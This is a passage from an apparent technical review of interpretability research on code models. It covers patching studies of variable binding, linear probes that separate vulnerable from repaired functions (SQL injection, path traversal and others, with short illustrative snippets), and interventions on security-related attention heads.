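The most detailed patching results come from Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a transformer from scratch on programs with 16 assignments and a final query. Here is a shortened example, built around a chain that they trace:

```
k = 2
d = k
b = 8
m = d
q = b
z = q
#z:
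```

The correct completion of the last line is 8, the value of `z`. The lines with `k`, `d` and `m` form a distractor chain. In the real programs, distractors could also branch off the queried chain. Each line had a 30% chance of assigning a digit and otherwise copied an earlier variable. The generator favoured longer chains so that most programs would contain several and a model couldn't succeed by picking the value of the longest one. The answer was one, two, three or four assignments away, in equal proportions.

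The model had 38 million parameters and 12 layers, each with eight attention heads, which are separate units that move information between positions. It was trained only on 450,000 programs, with each character as one token.

For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. By step 1,200 its accuracy had started to climb, and it reached 56%. The model still wasn't following assignments at this stage, but mostly gave the number on line 1, or the one on line 2 if that line had a number. This works surprisingly well because long chains tend to start early in the program. When the answer was on line 1, the model was right over 90% of the time. Anyone who saw only the average accuracy would have concluded that the model had some ability to track variables. After about step 14,000, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually above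 99.9%, wherever the answer was. Training with six different random seeds produced the same three stages.

To see how the final model finds the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the queried chain and patched one position or attention head at a time. In the example, the 8 travels along the chain like this (6.5 means head 5 in layer 6):

| Step | From | To | Main heads |
|---|---|---|---|
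| First hop | `8` in `b = 8` | `b` in `q = b` | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| Second hop | `b` in `q = b` | `q` in `z = q` | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, shared with the third hop |
| Third hop | `q` in `z = q` | `z` in the query | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, shared with the second hop |
| Answer | `z` in the query | the colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

For a head to copy from the right line, something at `8` has to indicate that this number belongs to `b`. Wu and colleagues found small parts of the vector that could do this. Of the main components of the vectors entering layer 6, they found 10 that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable name on its left. Swapping only the number components between programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name components did so 87% of the time. The vector at `8` therefore seems to contain both the number and its variable's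 name, so that a head at a later `b` can find the vector by the name and copy the number.

The model kept using the line-1 shortcut. When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two or more assignments, the first layer moved the number straight to the colon, bypassing the chain. The shortcut also generalised badly to other program lengths. For answers on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply when programs had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, while for later answers it stayed high from 2 to 25 lines. Patching only programs with the answer on line 1 would have wrongly suggested that this model doesn't follow assignments. Web code often reads its request fields near the top of a function, so a patching study of taint should vary where the source appears.

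In four-hop programs, patching one position at a time failed to trace the number past the second position in the chain, although the model answers almost all of these programs correctly. On longer chains, the number may take several routes at once. The model also resolved chains of up to 13 assignments with high accuracy, which a 12-layer network can't do at one hop per layer. If those programs still had 16 assignments, though, at most three were outside the chain, so the model had few wrong numbers to choose from.

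Wu and colleagues also used linear probes to try to read the current value of every variable at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the right value for only 31% of assigned variables and the complete state for 9% of lines. This failure is misleading, because the patches show that the model keeps the numbers it needs at the right-hand sides of the queried chain, while the probes were applied at the line breaks.

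### Pretrained models look up the value last

Pretrained models do worse on these chains. Jin and colleagues tested 13 base models with up to 32 billion parameters on programs with three chains, and measured the longest chain each could follow with at least 80% accuracy. These lengths ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2. Qwen3-8B was right 83.5% of the time on chains of three lines, 54% on four and 41.5% on five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The original SQL injection example needs three assignments to get from the request field to the query. Its meaningful names may help a model, but a chain of that length is near the limit of what most of these models can follow without writing out steps.

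Jin and colleagues patched both values and pointers. In Qwen3-8B, changing the number or noun at the start of the chain had almost no effect outside its own position until about layer 32 of 36, when the model copied the value to the final position. Changes to pointers reached the final position earlier, beginning with the pointer nearest the question. So Qwen3-8B first locates the value and then copies it in one late step, whereas Wu and colleagues' model passes the value down the chain.

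In a model that works this way, the vector at `query` might encode which chain the variable belongs to but not whether that chain starts from a request field. A taint probe on that vector would then fail. Jin and colleagues could decode chain membership in Qwen3-8B only for the first four lines of a chain.

Jin and colleagues added 65,537 parameters to a single layer of Qwen3-8B and trained only those. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99% with two chains in a regular order, and to 76.5% when the chains were randomly interleaved. The added parameters act on each position separately, so the original attention heads must still move all the information between lines. When Jin and colleagues stopped each line from attending to the line that defines its right-hand variable in layers 14 to 22, accuracy fell to between 48% and 55%, which is chance for two chains. Blocking the same attention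 in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or more. The modified model clearly uses these links between lines. But because the new parameters were trained on this task, the result is stronger evidence of what Qwen3-8B's weights make possible than of what the model does on its own.

None of these chains tests what happens when a program overwrites a tainted variable. The closest evidence comes from *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026). Its prompts describe boxes that each contain an object, swap the contents of two boxes, and ask what is in one of them. A model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads the swap, or keep the original record and apply the swap when it answers. Patching experiments on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters suggested that the models apply the swap when they answer. Patches at the final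 position had more effect than patches at the end of the swap sentence, and information about the object came directly from its original mention. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

If models treat overwritten variables in the same way, the activations could still encode the tainted assignment to `key` after `key = "guest"`, and a probe at that point might still detect taint. But the study used English sentences, and a swap keeps both values, whereas an assignment discards the old one.

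*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes retrieval by position in the context, by the queried name, and by a direct pointer to the answer. Unless experimenters shuffle the order of the lines, they may mistake retrieval by position, such as "the second assignment", for a link to a particular variable.

### Does syntax get in the way of learning links?

Wu and colleagues' model took thousands of training steps to move from shortcuts to following the actual links between variables. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) proposes that this takes so long because frequent, predictable syntax dominates early training and suppresses the learning of those links. The paper supports this with a theory and measurements, but the two match less closely than it suggests.

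The theory starts from the shape of the loss, the error that training reduces. Near its minimum, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx L^* + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k e_k^2$$

where $e_k$ is the distance from the minimum in direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the curvature in that direction. The gradient in each direction is $\lambda_k e_k$. If the curvature is 100 for syntax and 1 for variable links, equal errors produce a gradient 100 times larger for syntax, so training fixes syntax first.

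That explains why links are learned late, but it doesn't show that syntax suppresses them. In this approximation, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies each $e_k$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_k$, whatever the other errors are. Links improve slowly because their own curvature is low. Syntax affects them only indirectly, because high curvature anywhere requires a small learning rate.

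The second part of the theory does describe suppression. If an attention head's score for a punctuation mark exceeds its score for the right variable by $d$, the variable gets a weight of about $e^{-d}$, which is about 0.7% when $d = 5$. The gradient on the variable's score is proportional to that weight, so once a head attends mostly to punctuation, training does very little to shift its attention to the variable.

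Zhao and Du also predict that, given `a = 42`, `b = a` and a question about `b`, training will establish the link from `b` to `a` before any direct link from `b` to 42. They argue that the general pattern "a variable points to its definition" occurs in far more training examples than any particular value does. Over $N$ examples, the signal grows in proportion to $N$ and random noise in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows as $\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 examples of the pattern and 100 of the value, the ratio would be ten times higher for the pattern. This assumes that each example contributes about equally to either link and that the noise is independent.

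The best experimental support comes from transformers with three or four layers trained on synthetic code. Blocking the gradients from syntax tokens or removing most of the syntax from the programs made the models learn variable links sooner, and adding noise to the gradients of variable tokens made them learn the links later. But all the reported runs used the same random seed. To check the curvature assumption, Zhao and Du perturbed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by equal amounts in different directions. The loss rose by about 1.4 in syntax directions and by less than 0.2 in variable directions. However, this model is fully trained, and the theory concerns early training.

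Zhao and Du didn't really test the predicted order of learning. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with published training checkpoints, they chose the head that attended most to the correct preceding variable at the end of training, then looked at the same head at two earlier checkpoints. This shows when the link to the intermediate variable appears, but testing the order would also require tracking a head chosen for its attention to the value. The links in code formed later and reached less far than those in English. Zhao and Du attribute this to both the syntax of code and the small share of code in Pythia's training data, but the experiment can't separate the two. The pointers-first result in Qwen3-8B doesn't establish the order of learning either, because it concerns the order of layers in one run.

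Finally, Zhao and Du hid one use of a variable in real code and had models fill it in. They identified the eight attention heads that attended most from a variable's use to its definition, and either switched them off or fine-tuned the model with an added penalty:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s_{\text{definition}} - \bar{s}_{\text{distractors}})\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{definition}}$ is the head's attention score for the definition, $\bar{s}_{\text{distractors}}$ is its average score for distractor tokens, and $m$ is the margin by which the definition has to win. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

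| Version of the model | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.890 | 0.861 |
| Eight link heads off | 0.853 | 0.821 |
| Eight random heads off | 0.882 | 0.862 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.893 | 0.872 |
| Fine-tuning for sharper attention, with no target | 0.903 | 0.880 |
| Fine-tuning with the link penalty | 0.909 | 0.884 |

The link penalty added 1.9 points in Python and 2.3 in JavaScript, compared with 0.3 and 1.1 from ordinary fine-tuning. But encouraging heads to concentrate their attention, without specifying where, achieved over two thirds of the link penalty's gain. Only the remaining 0.6 points in Python and 0.4 in JavaScript support teaching links specifically.

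In the modified Qwen3-8B, Jin and colleagues found that removing ten heads that read the preceding link cut accuracy from 89% to 53%, while removing ten random heads matched by layer cut it only to 83%. This suggests that the model uses the link heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing such heads with others from the same layers, on data not used to choose them.

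A bigger problem for taint is that Zhao and Du label the first occurrence of a name as its definition and every later occurrence as a use. If a program assigns a request field to `key`, overwrites it with `"guest"` and then uses `key` in a query, their rule still links the query to the request field. Training on these labels rewards a model for ignoring overwrites, which a taint tracker has to account for.

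### When names and values disagree

The variables in all these chains have arbitrary names. When names are meaningful, a model may rely on them more than on the code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, tested this with three versions of 45 short Python functions. In the first version, the code matched its names and comments. The second changed a name or comment to contradict the code, for instance by replacing "even" with "odd". The third kept the original wording and changed the code.

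Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted what each function returns. Their accuracy was 73 to 89% when the wording and code agreed, 33 to 64% when the wording was misleading, and 33 to 44% when the code was changed. The average drop was 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the wording implied, and these made up as much as 49% of responses. When the models wrote unit tests for the functions instead, many of the expected values were wrong in the same way.

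These figures overstate how often names mislead models in ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only functions on which the conflict misled at least one of the four models. The effect itself is still hard to dispute. It also qualifies Li and colleagues' finding that neutral names barely lowered accuracy, because a model that works nearly as well without informative names can still be misled by wrong ones.

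Patching showed where the wording affects the answer. In one example, the correct answer was `True` and the misleading word "odd" implied `False`. Patching from the misleading version into the accurate one shifted the answer most at the changed word in an early layer, at the `0` in the code's test for even numbers in later layers, and at the last token in layers near the end. The `0` is identical in both versions, so the word "odd" had changed how the model represented code that determines the result.

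The other functions followed a similar pattern:

| Position | Layer with the strongest effect (median) | Recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| Last token | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

Values near 1 are unsurprising at the changed tokens and the last token, since the changed tokens are the only difference in the input and the last token produces the answer. The main finding is the recovery at the tokens in between, though there were few of these, with a median of one per run. Their average recovery of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because Abdelsalam and colleagues ignored positions with a recovery below 0.3 and took the best layer for each group.

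Researchers running a patching study of taint could easily mistake the effect of a name like `user_input` for that of a taint label, so they too should use each name for both tainted and untainted variables.

### From copied numbers to taint labels

These results show that transformers can follow links between variables and use them to answer, but taint tracking requires several things that copying never tests:

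```python
name = request.args["name"]
greeting = "Dear " + name         # two inputs
greeting = greeting.upper()       # new value, same taint
if preview:
    greeting = "DEAR GUEST"       # clean on this path only
greeting = escape(greeting)       # clean for SQL
```

In a chain of copies, every variable has exactly one source, so a model can trace a value by following one pointer per line. The second line here has two inputs, and a model that followed only the first would arrive at the harmless constant `"Dear "`. The branch poses the same problem because a value can come from either of two paths, and the chain programs contain no branches.

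Copying a value also can't remove a property from it, so these experiments don't test anything like a sanitizer. They don't include function calls either, where a model has to link an argument to a parameter with a different name, or already know what a library function such as `escape` does.

The biggest gap is that the value never changes in a chain of copies. If the first variable holds 8, so does the last, and patching can't distinguish a model that carries a label from one that carries the value itself. In the program above, by contrast, `upper()` changes the text but not the taint.

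Wu and colleagues' method of swapping a few components could test for such a label. An experimenter would find the components that distinguish request fields from program settings, then swap only those components in programs that read uploaded files, after an operation like `upper()`. If the model has a general taint label, its answer to "Can a user influence `greeting`?" should change, while its answer to "What text does `greeting` start with?" should stay the same.

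## Probes trained on vulnerable and repaired code

Most attempts to read security information from a model's activations use pairs of functions, one from before a security fix and one from after it. Such pairs are easy to collect because disclosed flaws in open-source software are listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue, and researchers can often use a flaw's entry to find the code change that fixed it.

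The vulnerable and repaired versions of a function share an author, a project, a purpose and nearly all of their text. A probe given equal numbers of each can't tell them apart by the project's style or by the type of flaw the code is prone to, because a function that queries a database still does so after the repair. Any difference the probe detects must come from the lines that the fix changed, or from their effect on how the model represents the rest of the function.

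Four of the flaw types in these collections depend on taint:

| Flaw | Where the untrusted input ends up | A common repair |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | in a database command | pass the value through a placeholder |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | in a command for the operating system | pass the arguments as a list, without a shell |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | in a web page that runs in someone's browser | escape the characters that HTML treats as code |
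| Path traversal (CWE-22) | in the name of a file to open | check that the path stays inside the permitted folder |

The vulnerabilities in collections of C code are mostly memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer. Taint can matter there too, because an attacker may control the length that causes the error. But the flaw in the function is usually a missing bounds check, and the length often comes from elsewhere in the program.

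This function has a path traversal flaw:

```python
path = os.path.join(BASE, request.args["file"])
return open(path).read()
```

A user who asks for `../../etc/passwd` can read a file outside the folder `BASE`. The repaired version first works out where the path really leads:

```python
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(BASE, request.args["file"]))
if not path.startswith(BASE + os.sep):
    abort(403)
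return open(path).read()
```

A probe that distinguishes these versions may be detecting whether unchecked user input reaches `open`, or it may be detecting `realpath`, `abort`, or the two extra lines. The label doesn't show which, because it applies to the whole function.

### From four taint flaws to other flaws

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of nine flaw types, including the four above. They used pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from the SVEN collection and read the model's vector at the last token. For Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the probes classified 69%, 79% and 82% of functions correctly. When the researchers instead prompted the same models with a description of the flaw and four examples, and asked whether the code had that flaw, accuracy was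 51%, 49% and 40%.

Each probe was trained on only 50 to 150 functions, although each vector contains thousands of numbers. Yu and colleagues drew the training functions at random and don't mention keeping the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function in the same split. A probe trained and tested on SQL injection may just learn how programmers usually repair it.

Ivan Wiryadi addressed this last problem in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* by testing probes on flaws different from those they were trained on. For each model, he trained one linear probe on SVEN's Python pairs for the four taint flaws, then applied it without retraining to 234 real Python vulnerabilities from another collection, PatchEval. None of these vulnerabilities has any of the four flaws' CWE labels. The comparison is simplest for the 147 vulnerabilities whose fix changed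 a single function.

The score is the *paired win rate*, the share of vulnerabilities for which the probe rates the vulnerable version above its repair. Guessing gives 50%. When a fix changed several functions, Wiryadi averaged the differences. These are the win rates in per cent, including those for 169 further vulnerabilities that do carry one of the four labels:

| Model | Other flaws, one function changed (147) | Other flaws, all (234) | The four taint flaws (169) |
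|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2 | 66.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2 | 69.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8 | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4 | 66.7 | 66.3 |

Every result in the first column is significantly above 50%, though the lowest has a 95% confidence interval that starts at 52.7%. So the probes also work on flaws that were absent from their training, but only by a modest margin.

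The last two columns are more informative about taint. If the probes had learned to detect tainted data at a sink, they should do much better on the four taint flaws than on the rest. Probes on the two Qwen models do about ten points better, but for the other three models the difference is under three points, and for Llama it is slightly negative. Most of what those three probes learned from taint flaws seems to apply just as well to other flaws. However, Wiryadi excluded flaws by CWE number, so the 234 could include other taint flaws, such as server-side request forgery, where an attacker chooses an address for the server to contact.

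### The same models' answers

Wiryadi also asked the five models directly whether each function contained a vulnerability. He tried a plain question, one with worked examples, and one that asked for reasoning first. The models gave the same verdict for the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function 72 to 97% of the time, and were right about both only 1 to 13% of the time.

A written "yes" or "no" is a coarse measurement, so he also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two words. These probabilities almost never tie, but they ranked the versions correctly only 34 to 58% of the time. The probe had the higher win rate for every model and every prompt. Its lead over the prompt with reasoning was statistically significant for only one of the five models, so its advantage is clear only over models that answer without reasoning first.

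The 34% is DeepSeek-Coder 33B's result with the plain question. It is well below chance, which means the model usually gave the repaired version the higher probability of being vulnerable. Reversing its answers would have ranked about 66% of the pairs correctly, more than the probe's 60.8%, although the two figures cover slightly different pairs because the model sometimes refused to answer. In this case the output did reflect the repair, but in the wrong direction. Yu and colleagues report a similar result for SQL injection, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B flagged 1% of the vulnerable functions and about 30% of the repaired ones. Perhaps visible security measures make a model more likely to flag code as vulnerable, though neither study tests this.

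The main weakness of Wiryadi's experiment is that it reports no simple baseline, such as a rule based on length or a classifier based on word counts. He kept all functions from one project on the same side of the split, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a project. But length could easily affect them, because most of them summarise a function by taking the highest value of each component over all its tokens. A function with more tokens has more chances to reach a high value.

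### The average repair as a direction

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied C code and found a much stronger signal within pairs. They used eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and three collections, with 1,618, 423 and 4,101 pairs. Instead of training a classifier to find the direction, they computed it from averages. With $\bar v$ for the mean vector of the vulnerable functions at some layer and $\bar s$ for that of the secure ones, the direction is

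$$\hat d = \frac{\bar v - \bar s}{\lVert \bar v - \bar s \rVert}$$

They then took pairs that had played no part in computing $\hat d$ and counted how often the vulnerable version lay further along it:

$$\text{alignment} = \text{share of pairs with } (v_i - s_i)\cdot \hat d > 0$$

Alignment was 87 to 88% from layer 3 to layer 23, against 50% for a random direction, and fell to 70% at layer 27. The direction barely changed between layers 3 and 23. Different groups of models averaged between 83% and 86%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

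Yet the same models' activations were of little use for judging a function by itself. When Melo and colleagues trained linear probes to label isolated functions as vulnerable or secure, the best AUROC was 0.648, and a small MLP did no better. They conclude that the models mainly encode which of two pieces of code is riskier, and only weakly encode whether a single piece of code is vulnerable.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Call a function's position along $\hat d$ its score, and suppose that the vulnerable version scores 1 higher than its repair on average. This difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.87. If it follows a normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, then the share of pairs in the right order is

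$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{0.87}\right) \approx 0.87$$

Scores differ much more between unrelated programs, say with a standard deviation of 1.86. The two functions that AUROC compares usually come from different programs. The average difference is still 1, but its standard deviation is now $\sqrt{2}\times 1.86 \approx 2.63$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2.63}\right) \approx 0.65$$

The word "relational" implies more than the results require. The models processed each function alone and never compared two versions. The researchers made the comparison afterwards by subtracting one vector from the other, which removes everything the two versions share. A small, consistent shift between versions, on top of large differences between programs, is enough to explain both numbers. In the same way, nearly everyone weighs more just after lunch than just before it, but a stranger's weight doesn't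 reveal whether they have eaten.

### The same pattern in newer models

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) found similar results with a more elaborate probe and three newer open models, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. The probe, which has about 570,000 parameters, reads the vectors at all of a function's tokens in four layers and learns which tokens to weight most. Training rewarded it for ranking vulnerable versions above their repairs, but in the test it scored each function separately.

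The test used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul dataset. The probe classified 59 to 60% of the functions correctly. It labelled both functions correctly in 20 to 22% of pairs, swapped the labels in 2 to 3%, and gave both functions the same label in the rest, about three quarters. The models' own yes-or-no answers to the same prompts were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the probe, or close to chance.

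The invented numbers above produce nearly the same pattern. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, accuracy is 61%, both versions are labelled correctly in about 22% of pairs, and the labels are reversed in about 1%. A small shift can therefore account for the second study as well, though this match doesn't prove that the scores really behave this way.

Lbath and Amini take the low share of reversed pairs as a sign that the probe detects the vulnerability itself rather than surface features that both versions share. But shared features can't separate the two versions, so the serious alternative is that the probe detects a feature only one version has, such as a check that the repair added.

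Two other experiments in the same paper are relevant to whether the probe follows taint. Replacing the learned weights with a plain average over all tokens lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, so the useful evidence is probably concentrated in a few tokens. Those tokens could equally be a dangerous call that receives tainted data or an added check. The prompts also described the surrounding project, including which inputs an attacker controls. A probe that follows taint should benefit from knowing the sources, but removing all the project context lowered accuracy by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error. PrimeVul's functions are short and many of their flaws concern memory, so the same experiment on web code might give a different result.

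### Was length controlled?

In Melo and colleagues' largest set of experiments, vulnerable functions were on average 20% longer than secure ones. They therefore regressed length out of the vectors and retrained the probes for isolated functions. The best AUROC for each model was between 0.64 and 0.66, practically the same as before.

That settles the matter for the AUROC but not for the alignment. Suppose that functions vary in length with a standard deviation of 30 lines and that every repair adds three lines. Length then ranks every pair correctly, but its AUROC on isolated functions is only

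$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}\times 30}\right) \approx 0.53$$

A cue can therefore distinguish the vulnerable function from its repaired version in every pair but barely help classify functions in isolation. Removing it would hardly change the AUROC, regardless of the effect on the alignment.

Melo and colleagues say that they also recomputed the direction after correcting for length, but they print no alignment figure from that check. Their description of it raises a further problem. They fitted the relation between length and activations separately for vulnerable and for secure functions. A standard regression leaves errors that average zero within each group it is fitted to. After the correction, both groups would have the same mean vector, zero, and

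$$\bar v' - \bar s' = 0$$

No direction would be left to test. The subtraction may have removed only the part that rises with length and kept each group's constant, but the paper doesn't specify this. Fitting one regression to both groups together would avoid the problem. Until someone reports the result with that correction, the 87 to 88% should count as uncontrolled for length.

Keeping pairs together has a smaller effect. Melo and colleagues compared a split that puts both versions of a function on the same side with an ordinary split that can separate them. The AUROC differed between the splits by 0.055 when the probe used the last token and by 0.016 when it used the average over all tokens, but they don't make clear which split scored higher. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one made a larger difference, raising the AUROC by 0.117.

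### Detecting the patch

Cichoń and Dmitruk provide the most direct evidence on what such probes detect. They trained linear probes on 67 models and versions of models, using 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, with no project in both the training and test sets. The probes ranked 76 to 83% of pairs correctly. However, the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always calling the shorter version vulnerable ranks more pairs correctly than any of the probes.

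On the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%, the median probe still ranked 78% correctly, compared with the 64% from word counts mentioned earlier. The activations therefore contain information beyond length and vocabulary that correlates with the label.

Cichoń and Dmitruk then tested the 125 pairs in which the repair had removed code. Median probe accuracy fell to 55%, close to chance. A probe that measured only length would have ranked nearly all of these pairs wrongly, while one that detected the flaw should have done about as well as on other pairs. The result fits a probe that has learned what typical repairs add, such as bounds checks, and so has little signal to use when a repair adds nothing. They conclude that the probe depends on code that a patch adds, and that its direction reflects a regularity of the data as much as a property of the model. The 55% is imprecise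 because there are so few pairs, and results for individual models ranged from 41% to 64%.

Model size made almost no difference either. The probe scored 80.5% on Qwen3-1.7B and 81.6% on Qwen3-14B, although larger models are usually better at following code. An untrained network might come close to these scores, but the study did not test one.

The formula that Melo and colleagues use invites the same objection. Because every vulnerable function has one secure partner, the difference between the two averages is also the average of the differences:

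$$\bar v - \bar s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i - s_i)$$

The direction is therefore the average change that a repair makes to the vector, with its sign reversed. An alignment of 87% means that most repairs move the vector in roughly the same way as the average repair. If most repairs add a check, that would be enough to produce this alignment.

Melo and colleagues concede that the direction may capture general signs of code change as well as vulnerability. They say researchers would need pairs from other kinds of edits to separate the two, such as refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. They found little suitable data for C, and a related collection for C++ has only 16 examples.

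They also computed a direction from one family of flaws and measured its alignment on another. Alignment averaged 83.9% over all combinations, but only 70 to 75% over those that involved injection flaws. (These figures average over all layers, including the late ones where alignment drops, so they aren't directly comparable with the 87 to 88%.) Injection depends most clearly on taint, so it should fit the shared direction best if that direction stood for tainted data reaching a sink, but it fits worst. A simpler explanation is that the families are repaired differently. Fixes for memory errors often add a test of a length or a pointer, while fixes for injection often replace a call or change how the program passes its arguments.

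A small experiment could separate taint from repair more cleanly than a collection of refactorings. It would replace `request.args["file"]` with the constant `"help.txt"` in both versions of the path traversal example. Both versions would then be safe because no untrusted data enters the function, but only one would have the check. A probe that tracks taint should give both a low score. If it still gives the version without the check a higher score, it is detecting the check.

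### Recognising the family of flaw

Probes distinguish flaw types much better than they distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. Melo and colleagues trained probes on vulnerable functions only to distinguish one CWE type from another, and the median AUROC was 0.877. Similar kinds of memory error were the hardest to separate, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72.

This result gives little evidence about whether the models represent the flaws themselves. Code with an SQL injection flaw accesses a database and code with a path traversal flaw opens files, and both still do so after the repair. Melo and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence that the models represent what code does. A probe trained on repaired functions would probably distinguish the same families nearly as well, which would be easy to check.

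In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict two measures of code complexity. One counts the independent paths through the code, and the other reflects the variety of its operators and operands. The probes did not classify vulnerabilities, although Wiryadi cites the study as earlier work that used linear probes to do so. They used the probe results to decide how many layers they could cut from a model before fine-tuning it to detect flaws, and to estimate how well it would then perform. Their 86.9% accuracy in identifying flaw types comes from the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show what a model represents before fine-tuning.

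The pruning results still suggest that identifying flaw types probably doesn't require following long chains of assignments. With 13 of its 18 layers removed, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model identified flaw types after fine-tuning about as well as the full model did. The patching experiments showed that a transformer often needs several layers to follow a chain of assignments, and the pruned model had only five.

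### Predicting a missing check before the code exists

Whether a code model will include a safety check might be determined before it writes the first line. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested this in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* with CodeLlama (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion). They gave the models short programming tasks in five languages from a benchmark that tests whether the finished code works and whether it is secure.

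To get both secure and insecure programs for the same task, the researchers made small random changes to the task description. They tried 18 changes at each token, some of which altered a single letter. One task asked for a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. DeepSeek-Coder normally included a check against path traversal, but when "otherwise," in the description became "otherwiseV", the model omitted the check, so a malicious archive could write files outside that folder.

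Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and task in which at least a tenth of the changes had altered the outcome. Each probe used the vector at the last token of the description to predict whether the resulting program would be both working and secure. The mean AUROC on held-out changes was about 0.70.

They then sorted the flaws into two groups of nine. In the input-handling group, untrusted input reaches a sink and the program needs a check or a sanitizer. In the group they call secure defaults, the programmer has to choose a safe setting, such as a strong encryption method. The probes did better on input handling, with a mean AUROC of 0.753 compared with 0.674 on secure defaults. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009).

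| Input handling | AUROC | Secure defaults | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.830 | Broken encryption (AES) | 0.761 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | File permissions | 0.728 |
| Path traversal | 0.749 | Weak encryption (RSA) | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak encryption (DSA) | 0.584 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines the overall shape of a function early, including whether it will contain a check, but selects individual settings only when it reaches them. They propose testing this by training probes on activations taken partway through writing the code. If they are right, these probes should predict the settings much better, while the results for input handling should hardly change.

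The result concerns planning, since no variable exists yet that could be tainted. It has some weaknesses even as evidence about planning. A program counts as a failure if it is secure but doesn't work, and the probes showed the same pattern when they predicted only whether the code would work. The advantage for input handling may therefore have little to do with security. The training and test data could also contain different changes to the same word. Where the position of a change largely decides the outcome, a probe could succeed by detecting which word was changed. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the flaws by hand and say that someone else should check the grouping.

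The score for XPath injection is the hardest to explain if the probes detect taint. XPath is a query language for XML documents, and XPath injection has the same structure as SQL injection, since untrusted text becomes part of a query in both. A probe that detected whether the model planned to let tainted data into a query should do about equally well on both, but the scores are 0.640 for XPath injection and 0.780 for SQL injection. Sternfeld and colleagues attribute the low score to the repair, which leaves the call in place and changes only the query string and its arguments. But the standard repair for SQL injection, a placeholder, does the same, so by this reasoning SQL injection should also score low. Each score is based on about one task per language, so the gap may come from the particular tasks.

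## Interventions on components linked to security

To test whether a model uses the security signals that probes detect, researchers disable individual attention heads, neurons or layers, or add a vector to the activations, and check whether the model's verdict or the code it writes changes.

### A circuit for judging C functions

*Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026) studied how Gemma-2-2b, a general model with two billion parameters, classifies code as vulnerable or safe. The study used 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable, and traced the model's computation with Circuit Tracer. This tool replaces the model's MLPs with approximations built from many small parts, few of which are active at once, and estimates how much each active part contributed to the output. For one function with a buffer overflow, 1,597 of the 9,944 parts examined were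 active. The paper's statement that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity is based on this one function.

To find the important attention heads, they gave each head a score:

$$I = (\bar m_{\text{vuln}} - \bar m_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{\text{safe}} - \bar H_{\text{vuln}})$$

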